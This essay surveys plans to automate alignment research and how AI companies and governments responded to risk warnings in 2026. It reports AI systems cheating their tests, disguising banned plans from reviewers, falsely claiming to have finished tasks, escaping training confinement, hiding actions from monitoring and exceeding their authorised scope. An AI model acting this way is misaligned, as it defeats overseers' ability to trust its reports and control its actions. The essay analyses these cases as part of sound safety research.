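Many people who expect developers to make AI safe because they know the danger also expect AI systems to do much of the work. If AI can speed up capabilities research, it may be able to speed up alignment research too. Developers could then fix as many problems when progress is fast as when it is slow, and each generation of AI could check the next more skillfully than people could. This works only if the AI systems' safety research is right, or if somebody notices when it's wrong.

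### From OpenAI's plan to today's programmes

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), by Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, is the best-known version of the plan. They argued that current alignment methods rely on people judging what a model does, and that people won't be able to judge systems much smarter than themselves. They therefore proposed to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher, run it on vast amounts of compute, and use it to align superintelligence. OpenAI promised the work 20 per cent of the compute it had secured by then and set a deadline of four years, or mid-2027.

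The first automated researcher would itself need aligning. AI systems would help people evaluate its work, an approach called scalable oversight. The team would automate the search for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble inside the model, and would deliberately train misaligned models to test whether its methods caught them. Leike and Sutskever added in a footnote that solving the problem included convincing other researchers, with evidence and arguments, that they had solved it.

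Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* recounts that the team later collapsed, but the idea survived. Leike, who now leads alignment science at Anthropic, doesn't think the field is ready to align systems smarter than people. But he considers it "much easier" to build a model that is as good as people at alignment research and that they trust to do it well.

Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that the leading companies currently try to give models a good character, use models to supervise the training of stronger ones, and watch closely for bad behaviour. He thinks this strategy could work, but that nobody has a strong argument that it will.

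### What the automated researcher would have to do

Suppose generation 6 of an AI system is helping to establish whether generation 7 is safe. Somebody has to choose a question, such as whether generation 7 lies to its testers, and a way to measure the answer. Somebody then runs the experiments, changes the training and measures again. Somebody also has to check the results for mistakes and work out whether fewer lies in the test mean a more honest system. Finally, somebody has to combine this finding with many others to judge how likely generation 7 is to be safe.

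*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes how a company might repeat this process for every generation. People first confirm that the initial system isn't scheming, or pursuing a hidden objective. That system helps gather the evidence about its successor, the successor does the same for the next generation, and people hand over more of the work each time. At first, people set the targets and weigh the evidence. Later, the AI systems invent the measures and write the safety judgements, and people read their reports as a funding body reads reports from the researchers it pays.

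AI won't automate all alignment work at once. In *Three types of automated alignment work*, Cotton-Barratt (2026) distinguishes between running experiments, the conceptual work of deciding what to aim for, and directly making a particular system more aligned. He counts designing tests as conceptual work because AI could easily automate the rest of experimental research without automating test design. A company could therefore have AI do most of its researchers' work and still depend on people for the hardest part.

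Running experiments is the safest step to leave to AI, because it is usually obvious when a program is broken. People most need to review the interpretation of the results and the final judgement, because a mistake there can lead a company to release a dangerous system with confidence. But these are also the steps where reviewers have the least to check an answer against.

### Ten failures and a score to improve

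*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) provides some of the best evidence that AI can already do useful alignment work. Copies of Claude Opus 4.8 tried to reduce ten failures, including deception, flattery, power seeking and cheating for reward, in small open models. Five copies worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each copy read the literature, proposed a method, described it in a short paper before seeing any result, and trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one chip.

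Each failure had three to five tests. Each test measured how much of the gap between the original model's result and a perfect one a method closed. These results were averaged so that a method scored zero overall if it failed to improve on even one test. The rules forbade copying answers from a stronger model or training on the test questions, and another copy of Claude read the code to enforce them. Methods didn't count if they made the model clearly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

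The AI researchers improved the scores for all ten failures. According to Diario TI's *Un estudio de Anthropic explora cómo la IA puede mejorar la seguridad*, the best methods closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap, depending on the failure. These methods also improved results on a test the AI researchers had never seen and worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. In longer automated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, the improved models did better in almost every comparison.

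Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 human researchers, who averaged 2.5 years of work on AI safety and were each given up to eight hours. The ideas covered seven of the failures, and on all seven the best AI method beat the best human one, after an average of 6.4 hours. But the people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing how they performed, while the AI's result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which were bound to score well by luck. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct comparison. A fairer test compared 30 runs in which the AI started from a human idea with 30 in which it chose its own direction, and the human ideas made no clear difference.

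One experiment came closer to aligning a successor. Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which was slightly more capable by one general index and had received only some of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet found a set of 2,400 training examples that closed 65 per cent of the gap on an automated audit of the ten failures. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72 per cent. But Sonnet was trying to improve the score on that same audit, so the result doesn't show that 2,400 examples can replace the rest of the training.

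The monitors found cheating by the AI systems doing the research in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 per cent. Usually the AI resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score, but in eight cases it tried to disguise a banned plan from its reviewer. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues reported came from these 39 attempts. The true rate could be higher because the monitors may have missed some cheating, though these systems weren't trying hard to hide it.

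The paper's title limits its claim to "well-characterized" failures, but the title of Anthropic's announcement, *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), omits that qualification. The qualification matters because people had already chosen the failures and built the tests. An AI researcher can't raise its score on a failure that has no test, and some failures may appear only after days of independent work, which is too long for a method that relies on hundreds of half-hour attempts. The Armstrong problem also remains, because a model may have learned to spot tests instead of becoming more honest, although the hidden test and the audits make this less likely.

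### Research without a score

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents much less help. They took questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was how the personas of language models are structured and how people can control them. The other was how to detect when the data given to a certain kind of model have changed. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, the model that did so well for Chen and colleagues, had six days, $3,000 of model use, and computers for experiments. The researchers who wrote the two papers then graded its work.

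The agents handled all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, with almost no help, though most of the team had expected them to get stuck on errors. But the graders gave the two papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents started with sensible hypotheses, much like the human authors', but dropped the ambitious ones within ten hours because of small, weak experiments. They never started over, and each finished with more than half of its model budget unspent.

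The AI reviewers' comments on the drafts were more useful than the agents' responses to them. In up to fifteen rounds of revision, the agent's reviewer never accepted a draft, and many of its criticisms matched those the human graders made later. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. This might mean that AI is better at judging research than producing it, which would help a plan that relies on AI reviewers. But Kirgis and colleagues point out that both papers deserved rejection, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

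Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating, and the agents reported their negative results honestly. But one agent tried a handful of ways to build its detector, failed, and concluded that no such detector could exist. An AI system doing safety research could make the same mistake by testing a model for deception in six ways, finding none, and concluding that the model is honest. The system could give a company this unsupported conclusion without trying to mislead anyone.

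Two questions are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers. Some of the team's leading members acknowledge that they are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. When the team repeated one question with GPT-5.6 Sol, most of the same weaknesses appeared. Companies have since released stronger models, so the results are better evidence of which steps are hard to automate than of how long they will stay hard.

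### Honest systems and undetected errors

Bowkis and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute argue that automating safety research could go disastrously wrong even if no AI system schemes. Their concern is that the research could look convincing and people could wrongly conclude from it that a successor system is safe. They set aside cases where AI sabotages the research, or where it finds no solution and everybody knows it.

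Research tasks can be crisp, with clear standards of success, or fuzzy, meaning that reasonable experts may disagree about them. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to judge, such as deciding whether a picture contains a bus. But alignment research has many fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed. For example, nobody can safely test whether a powerful system would seize control if it could, so researchers study substitutes, such as its answers in honesty tests, and have to judge how much they can learn from these about its conduct when it matters. Choosing which lines of research to pursue is another such task.

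Other sciences also make long-lasting mistakes. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether, until experiments and Einstein's theory led physicists to abandon the idea. They could be wrong for decades without serious harm. But if a company wrongly concludes that a dangerous system is safe, it may discover the mistake only by releasing the system.

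Human alignment researchers make errors too, but Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons to expect AI errors to be harder to find. Training rewards AI for work that people approve of, so the mistakes that remain tend to be those that people miss. AI also makes mistakes that a person probably wouldn't, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. Copies of one model share weights and training, so they are likely to make the same mistakes, and they can produce more research than anyone has time to read carefully. A method for aligning superintelligence might also depend on concepts that people can't understand, in which case no human reviewer could find a flaw in it.

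Bowkis and colleagues argue this point but don't measure how often such errors get past reviewers. They do cite results showing that current models behave worse on harder tasks. When a coding task was impossible, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29 per cent of samples. Many such errors are still fairly easy to catch, and may remain so if AI reviewers improve as quickly as AI researchers and don't share their blind spots.

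### Twenty results and one judgement

The reliability of a safety judgement can depend heavily on how many errors the reviewer catches. Suppose a judgement rests on 20 results, each with a 2 per cent chance of being wrong, and fails if any of them is wrong. If errors are independent, the chance that all 20 are right is 0.98²⁰, or about 0.67. A reviewer that catches and corrects 90 per cent of errors cuts the error rate to 0.2 per cent and raises that chance to about 0.96. A reviewer that shares the researchers' blind spots and catches only 20 per cent of errors raises it to about 0.72.

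AI could also let us base the judgement on many more results. The last column of the table shows what happens with 200 results. All the numbers are invented.

| Share of errors caught | All right, 20 results | All right, 200 results |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.67 | 0.02 |
| 20 per cent | 0.72 | 0.04 |
| 90 per cent | 0.96 | 0.67 |

With ten times as many results, the excellent reviewer lets through as many mistakes as got through before with no reviewer. But a company could ask for several studies that each support the same conclusion, so that one mistake wouldn't affect its judgement much. This works well only if the studies don't share a weakness.

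For example, suppose people start with a 10 per cent estimate that a successor is scheming. They run ten studies, each of which would miss a scheming system half the time and would never flag an honest one. None of the ten detects scheming. If the studies are independent, the chance that they would all miss a scheming system is 1 in 1,024, so the probability of scheming falls to about 1 in 9,000. But if there is a 10 per cent chance that all ten rely on a false assumption that would make them all miss a scheming system, the probability of scheming is about 1 in 90, a hundred times higher.

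Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that all assume the same theory of how AI personas work. Even if each paper's conclusions follow from that theory and its uncertainty is stated fairly, a judgement that combined the papers as independent evidence would be far too confident. Some shared assumptions are easy to spot, such as when two papers use the same technique, but nobody has a complete list of the rest.

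AI systems could learn to make these judgements better, but developers can't train them simply by rewarding answers that look right, because people are unreliable judges on these tasks. Developers could train them on easier tasks, such as predicting the results of experiments, and hope that the skill carries over. But they have no way to check the harder judgements, so they wouldn't know whether it had.

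One approach is to break a hard judgement into parts that people can check. In AI debate, two systems argue for opposite answers and a person decides which is right, ideally by examining one crucial step. But experts may still disagree about a step such as judging how relevant an experiment is, and existing methods offer no good way to combine uncertain, related answers into an overall judgement.

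Beth Barnes found another weakness of debate in experiments at OpenAI with human debaters. As Irving tells 80,000 Hours, the debaters argued about physics problems in front of a judge who didn't know the answers. A dishonest debater could win with a complicated false argument whose flaw neither side could find. When the honest debater said there was probably a mistake, the dishonest one replied that anybody who knew of a mistake should be able to point to it. Irving says nobody has a good solution, and he expects other forms of scalable oversight to have the same problem.

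Researchers can at least measure how bad these problems are. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having one team plant errors in a body of research and another try to find them with AI's help. They also suggest testing which methods help non-experts reach the right answer to questions that only experts can judge. Experiments like these could replace the invented 90 and 20 per cent with real figures, at least for errors that today's experts can recognise.

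### The last alignment work people do

In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Vincent Conitzer (2026) calls full automation of alignment research "a contradiction in terms", because creating the automated researcher would be the last alignment work that people did. Once they start the process and step back, the system is either aligned or it isn't. He considers one possible exception, in which the AI faithfully simulates people and so keeps getting something like human advice. Nobody can do this today, and a less faithful simulation would depend on the AI's own model of people, which might be wrong in the ways its makers were worried about.

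Conitzer doubts that people could do this last piece of work well, because they don't clearly know what they are preparing for. At an October 2026 event run by FAR.AI, a safety non-profit, his working group tried to list the conditions under which recursive self-improvement would make sense. Suggestions ranged from better cybersecurity to ensuring the AI wouldn't take over most of the universe with space probes. He thinks the members were imagining very different outcomes. If self-improvement goes ahead anyway, he would prefer some automated alignment to none, but he calls relying on it a "Hail Mary".

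His objection shows that people have to get the first automated researcher right, but it doesn't show that they can't. Leike hopes this will be easier than aligning a superintelligence directly. Alignment may also be a matter of degree. Irving suggests that a system with nearly good goals might guide its own training towards better ones, in which case people would only have to get its initial goals close enough. He adds that systems might also train themselves towards bad goals in the same way, and that nobody knows how close the initial goals would have to be.

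Most plans also keep people involved for several generations of AI systems, so the objection would apply only once human approval became a formality. The people involved might not notice when that happened. Conitzer compares them to judges who defer to an opaque computer score when deciding on bail.

### Proofs that a machine can check

Irving wrote *Automated alignment is harder than you think* with three other researchers, yet he too wants to automate much of alignment research. He is a cofounder and the chief scientist of Resolution, a new organisation that is betting heavily on mathematical theory. One reason for the focus on theory is that experiments on today's models may not show what happens above human level, where people can no longer reliably supervise the training. He recalls Sparrow, a DeepMind model that had learned to avoid racist statements when answering factual questions.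 After the team also trained it to write poetry, it readily wrote racist poems.

Researchers can't experiment on a superintelligence before one exists, but they can model one mathematically. They could then ask whether a method such as debate would still work if the debaters had abilities the judge lacked. Irving says companies do hardly any work of this kind. Resolution also plans small experiments that each isolate a single expected obstacle, and its first research areas include learning theory, complexity theory, personas and philosophy. Irving doesn't expect all of them to succeed.

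Theory may be easier to automate safely than experiments, because a computer can check a formal proof step by step. The check doesn't depend on how persuasive the proof looks, whether the AI that wrote it was honest, or whether a reviewer shares that AI's blind spots. In the 20-result example, the chance of an undetected error in such a proof would be close to zero. Because each proof clearly passes or fails, the checks also provide a good training signal, so AI systems may improve faster at this work than at research whose results are harder to judge.

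As with any safety proof, somebody still has to judge whether the mathematical model resembles a real AI system. Bowkis and colleagues expect people to make mistakes on fuzzy tasks like this. But a proof requires people to write down their assumptions, which makes the mistaken ones easier to find.

Irving hopes only to show that one training method fails at a particular obstacle while another gets past it, and then to persuade companies to test the better one at full scale. Nobody can currently prove, even in a toy setting, that scalable oversight would work. He thinks superintelligence will most likely arrive within two or three years, so he needs automation to make theoretical work go much faster than usual. He also warns that the methods that work may be more expensive and perhaps two to ten times slower than those that don't, and that a company in a race would find it hard to switch to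 them.

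## What people have done after being warned

A safe way to build AI that takes twice as long as a dangerous one helps only if developers choose it or someone forces them to use it. Muehlhauser's optimist expected people in power to take such measures once they saw the danger. We can check that expectation against what people have done about several dangers they saw coming, including this one.

The history of nuclear weapons has encouraged some people about AI and alarmed others. Muehlhauser's *Elites and AI* (2013) collects opinions on whether the powerful would cope with AI. Jonah Sinick, a former researcher at the charity evaluator GiveWell, was hopeful partly because only two nuclear weapons had ever been used, although more than 10,000 existed. The philosopher Ken Taylor was less hopeful. He pointed out that nuclear technology arose in wartime, when people were unlikely to use it well,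 and he expected AI to arrive in a world just as badly run.

### Six earlier dangers

| Danger | How clear it was | Remedy | Cost of the remedy | Could others see who complied? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroids | Clear, with odds that astronomers could calculate | Find them early and deflect them | Small | Nobody had to comply |
| Ozone depletion | A good theory in 1974, a measured hole in 1985 | Substitute chemicals | Modest | Mostly |
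| Climate change | Clear in outline by 1990 | Clean energy, at first incomplete | Very large, but falling | Mostly |
| Nuclear weapons | Obvious from 1945 | Disarmament or restraint | Giving up a decisive weapon | Tests and missiles yes, stored warheads hardly |
| Biological weapons | Clear | Not making them | Small for a nuclear power | Hardly |
| Recombinant DNA | Speculative | Wait, then use sealed laboratories | Months of delay | Fairly well |

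Asteroids are the easiest case, because nobody profits from an impact and one country can do the work for everyone. In 1998 NASA set out to find 90 per cent of the near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre across within ten years, and it finished only slightly late. In 2022 it crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid and changed its orbit. But Congress had also asked NASA to find 90 per cent of near-Earth asteroids over 140 metres across by 2020. Although nobody opposed the search, NASA had found fewer than half by then, largely for lack of money.

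In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in refrigerators and spray cans, would damage the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. Manufacturers disputed this for years. British scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica in 1985, and two years later governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, which limited CFC production. Every country has since joined. A few companies made most of the world's CFCs, and they could also sell the substitutes. The treaty restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and a fund later helped poorer countries pay for the change. In 2018 scientists noticed that emissions of one banned CFC were rising again. They traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell.

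Governments promised in 1992 to prevent dangerous climate change, but carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are now more than 60 per cent higher than they were in 1990. The whole economy depended on fossil fuels, and until recently the alternatives usually cost more. Solar power is now so cheap that many people buy it without thinking about the climate. Secrecy isn't the main reason emissions rose, since it is fairly easy to estimate how much fuel a country burns.

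Governments knew after 1945 that nuclear weapons were dangerous. The United States proposed international control of atomic energy in 1946, but the Soviet Union rejected the plan, and by the mid-1980s the world had about 70,000 warheads. It now has about 12,000. Nine countries have nuclear weapons, far fewer than President Kennedy feared in 1963. No country has used one in war since Nagasaki, partly because of luck. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported American missiles that didn't exist, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, guessed correctly that it was a false alarm.

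Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems who feared several new technologies, drew the most hope from the United States' decision to give up developing biological weapons without preconditions. In an essay that Muehlhauser quotes, Joy called this a "shining example of relinquishment." He thought the United States had done it because such weapons take enormous effort to create but are easy to copy, so terrorists might end up with them.

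The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned the weapons but did not provide for inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its own programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. Russia did not admit to the programme until 1992. American and Soviet leaders both understood what these weapons could do, but the Americans concluded that the world was better off without them, while the Soviets saw an advantage in being the only ones to have them.

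The closest precedent for researchers stopping their own work comes from recombinant DNA research, which joins genes from different organisms. In 1974 Paul Berg and other leading biologists asked colleagues worldwide to postpone certain experiments that might create a dangerous microbe. As far as anyone knows, their colleagues complied. In February 1975 a conference at Asilomar in California replaced the moratorium with safety precautions, which the American government turned into guidelines the next year. But the pause lasted only about seven months and affected few laboratories, most of which depended on public money. The feared microbe never appeared, and the authorities later relaxed the rules. The episode is therefore good evidence that scientists can pause their work, but not that this pause prevented a disaster.

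### What went with success

The responses to warnings about ozone loss, recombinant DNA and the larger asteroids turned out best. In all three cases the remedy was cheap compared with the possible harm, and the people who had to change their behaviour didn't lose much. How clear the danger was seems to have mattered less. Biologists paused experiments because of a risk they had only guessed at, while governments that understood nuclear weapons built tens of thousands of them. Being able to see who complied helped with ozone, and the lack of inspections helped the Soviet Union to cheat on the Biological Weapons Convention, but the response to climate change suggests that visibility does little when the remedy is expensive.

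AI is a hard case by this standard. Researchers haven't agreed on a remedy other than delay, and developers expect to earn enormous sums from the systems they would be delaying. The nearest comparison is probably nuclear weapons, a danger that people have reduced and survived but not removed.

Six cases can't support much more than that. The features also tend to occur together, since a cheap remedy usually leaves fewer people with a reason to resist or cheat, so we can't tell which of them led to success. And anyone who checks enough features will probably find one that matches all six outcomes by chance. If a feature has nothing to do with success and is present in each case with a probability of one half, it has a 1 in 64 chance of matching all six. Someone who tries 20 such features has about a 27 per cent chance of finding at least one perfect match.

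The selection of cases is also skewed. A danger that killed everyone would have left nobody to record it, so the human record looks better than it should. But people forget dangers that somebody dealt with early and quietly, which makes the record look worse. There is no good way to tell which error is larger.

### Who has accepted the warning about AI

In March 2023 an open letter called for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, but no leading company paused. Two months later hundreds of researchers and executives, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement included no specific actions for them to take.

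A statement in October 2025 went much further, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely. Scientists and public figures of very different politics signed it, but the heads of those three companies did not. In July 2026, employees of the leading companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", and in September Anthropic's chief executive adopted the phrase.

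Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) argues for slowing gains in AI capabilities, but not for halting training. He had changed his mind because AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the whole internet with a network of hijacked computers. He proposed that every frontier company give outside evaluators roughly the access an employee has, that companies in democratic countries coordinate on safety standards and speed, and that governments then try to coordinate worldwide.

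Amodei still thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023. Models then couldn't deceive people or act on their own to any serious degree, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models do misbehave in ways worth studying, and he believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. His argument is a fair reply to people who call every refusal to pause reckless. It also means that a warning can come too early to be useful, and that useful warnings may come when little time is left.

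Connor Martin, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, notes in Homeland Security Newswire's *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed with Amodei within 24 hours.

### How large people think the risk is

People who agree that a risk exists can still disagree about its size by a factor of a hundred. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. The median researcher gave a 5 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe. Another group was asked how likely this was to happen because people couldn't control AI, and gave a median of 10 per cent. The narrower outcome can't be more likely than the broader one, so many of these people probably had no settled number in mind.

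Forecasters with a good record on other questions were much less worried than AI specialists. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100 was about 0.4 per cent, against 3 per cent for the specialists. Months of debate barely changed either group's estimate. The estimates predate the newest systems, but similar disagreement persists among people who know those systems. Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, warned in September 2026 that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, echoed the warning. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in November that the right choices could make the risks "very small", as Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On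 Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this optimistic view more than he argues for it.

The size of the risk matters because delay can also do harm. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, so people could die because of a slower pace. Suppose that a pause would halve the risk of catastrophe, and that everyone considers the lost benefits as bad as a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe. Someone who puts the risk at 0.4 per cent should then oppose the pause, because it would reduce the risk by only 0.2 percentage points, while someone who puts it at 5 per cent should support the pause, because it would reduce the risk by 2.5 points. Both could have signed the one-sentence statement of 2023 in good faith.

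The public seems more willing to wait. In a 2025 survey of 2,000 American adults, 64 per cent said that superhuman AI should never be built, or not until it is proved safe and controllable, and only 5 per cent favoured the current fast, lightly regulated development. The Future of Life Institute commissioned the survey, and it had an interest in the result because it had organised the October statement. People who tell a pollster they want to wait may also not care enough to change their vote.

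### What the companies did

Anthropic, the company that talked most about the danger, loosened its own rules in early 2026. It had promised to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. According to Semafor, a revised policy that took effect on 24 February dropped that promise, and Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Nobody at the company had become less informed about AI risk. If awareness were enough, Anthropic would be one of the last companies we should expect to make such a change.

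In August, after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it was preparing to release, and delayed its largest planned training run until August 28. Anthropic stopped external cybersecurity tests and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) compared the mood to a motor race under a yellow flag, when drivers slow down and may not overtake, but acknowledged that the analogy was imperfect because no formal agreement required the companies to slow down.

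On 20 September an OpenAI model got limited access to the internet during training, and the company stopped training its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that during the pause OpenAI set teams of agents to break out of their confinement, and they succeeded through previously unknown flaws. Some found ways to reach the live internet or to communicate with agents they were supposed to be isolated from. OpenAI says it fixed the problems, and training resumed on 1 October.

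OpenAI paused frontier training to overhaul its security, but outsiders have had to take part of the result on trust. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit that studies AI safety, separately found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. By then OpenAI had also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

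In late September Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, because in internal tests the model didn't reliably keep to what it was authorised to do. This is harder to dismiss as public relations than a promise about future models, since OpenAI had already paid to build the model and was about to sell it.

Anthropic's largest step was to put off pretraining its next model from November until at least January, which Amodei disclosed in a second essay on 30 November. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage, in which a model learns its basic abilities from a huge body of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that no incident prompted the delay, and that six weeks is "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than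 a few months apart. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) adds that dozens of engineers have moved from improving capabilities to safety and security work, and that more than 100 other employees are following. Smaller research projects continue, and Amodei says he will extend the delay if security hasn't improved enough by January.

Anthropic will also try a waiting period. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research on making later models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require every frontier company to wait 60 to 90 days.

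### How much time the delays bought

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates the effects of these steps using a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project. His median estimate is that the six-week delay in pretraining postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. The effect is so small because research continues during the six weeks, and the company can use what it learns once pretraining starts.

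The waiting period does more because it applies again with each new model. Lifland estimates that a 14-day wait, if Anthropic kept to it throughout the period of rapid self-improvement, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by about three and a half to five. That generously assumes that the wait began in January 2027 and covered every small improvement. All these numbers are medians of very wide ranges, and they come from a model of a process that nobody has observed.

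Even the longest of them is shorter than the six months that one repair took in the earlier invented example. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, more than the American lead over China allows. He also thinks companies should pause AI research and development as soon as possible while governments negotiate. Amodei thinks a full pause is infeasible and undesirable, partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build AI first.

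Others doubt that the delay hurt Anthropic. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or can check when training starts. Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in its stock market prospectus, filed on 26 October, and it released new models on schedule ten days before its shares began trading. The shares rose about 7 per cent on the day the essay came out, though index funds had to buy them that day for unrelated reasons.

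The prospectus can also support Anthropic's account. A company takes a legal risk if it misleads investors, so Tech Trenches accepts that something really did change. Anthropic had arguably made a bigger sacrifice earlier in the year, when it held back its Mythos model from February to June. Amodei said in October that the company had probably lost a significant part of a lead of several months by doing so.

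A few hours after Amodei's essay, OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future* (2026), which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) explains that the company would base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and will publish its own progress on this measure even though the information is commercially sensitive. To pass each threshold, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate. OpenAI also says the September pause had a "real competitive cost", and that it would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control of the future. Altman, its chief executive, calls the limits a high-level idea whose details will matter a lot. Until somebody supplies them, the proposal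 doesn't prevent OpenAI from training any particular model.

### What the governments did

On 29 September, President Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a voluntary accord on "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. The Associated Press reported that the accord provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. It has no legal force, although Trump called it morally binding.

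He has kept refusing to go further. At a summit of Pacific countries in Shenzhen on 19 November, he told other leaders that the United States opposed "anything to control or stifle" the technology and wouldn't allow it. In the same speech, quoted at length in The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026), he called AI "almost completely good" but said it had some bad elements that needed very careful management. So the president has heard the warning and accepts some of it, but he disagrees with Amodei about how serious those elements are and what managing them requires.

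The United States and China have at least begun to talk. In September they agreed to exchange views on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints both governments' announcements, which differ mainly in what they call the technology. Neither announcement limits what either country may build. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), the American Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, also expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release.

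When Trump met President Xi in Shenzhen, they agreed that people should always take part in military decisions involving AI. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that Xi also called for the two countries to keep AI under human control, and that the United States will continue to restrict sales of advanced chips to China.

The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis nearly led to war. It gave them a quick way to clear up misunderstandings, but their combined stock of warheads still roughly doubled over the next two decades. A channel for reporting AI incidents could likewise help in an emergency without doing much to slow AI development.

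American policy may change. The Republicans lost ground in the November midterm elections, and Lotz reports growing calls to restrict AI as power shifts in Washington. Amodei wants any federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed. At the beginning of December, though, companies were still setting their own limits on the pace of frontier AI in the United States.

### Costly decisions or reversible ones

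An optimist could find this record fairly encouraging. A 2023 call for a six-month pause achieved nothing. But in the five months after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped its most important training twice and withheld a finished model, Anthropic delayed its next model, executives at rival companies endorsed slowing down, and two hostile governments agreed to warn each other of accidents. By comparison, thirteen years passed between Molina and Rowland's paper on ozone depletion and the Montreal Protocol. Few people in 2023 would have predicted that companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars would do any of this so soon.

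A pessimist can accept every item on that list and point out that each company chose its own terms. OpenAI decided when its systems were safe enough to resume training, and Anthropic will decide in January whether it is satisfied. In February, Anthropic dropped the one promise that might have forced a company to stop for a long time. Anthony Ohemeng-Boamah argues in the Mail & Guardian that voluntary restraint is unlikely to be enough in a race for dominance and profit, and that governments and companies are asking the rest of the world to bear the risks of that race.

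Wei Dai, a cryptographer whom Muehlhauser also quotes, described a scenario that somewhat resembles 2026. He argued that even if things went fairly well, with steady progress in AI and apparent progress in controlling it, some system would probably escape control eventually. There might be a "last-minute scramble by mainstream elites" to slow things down, but he thought it would probably come too late. The events on the optimist's list could be the start of either such a scramble or a successful response, so they are little help in telling which is under way.

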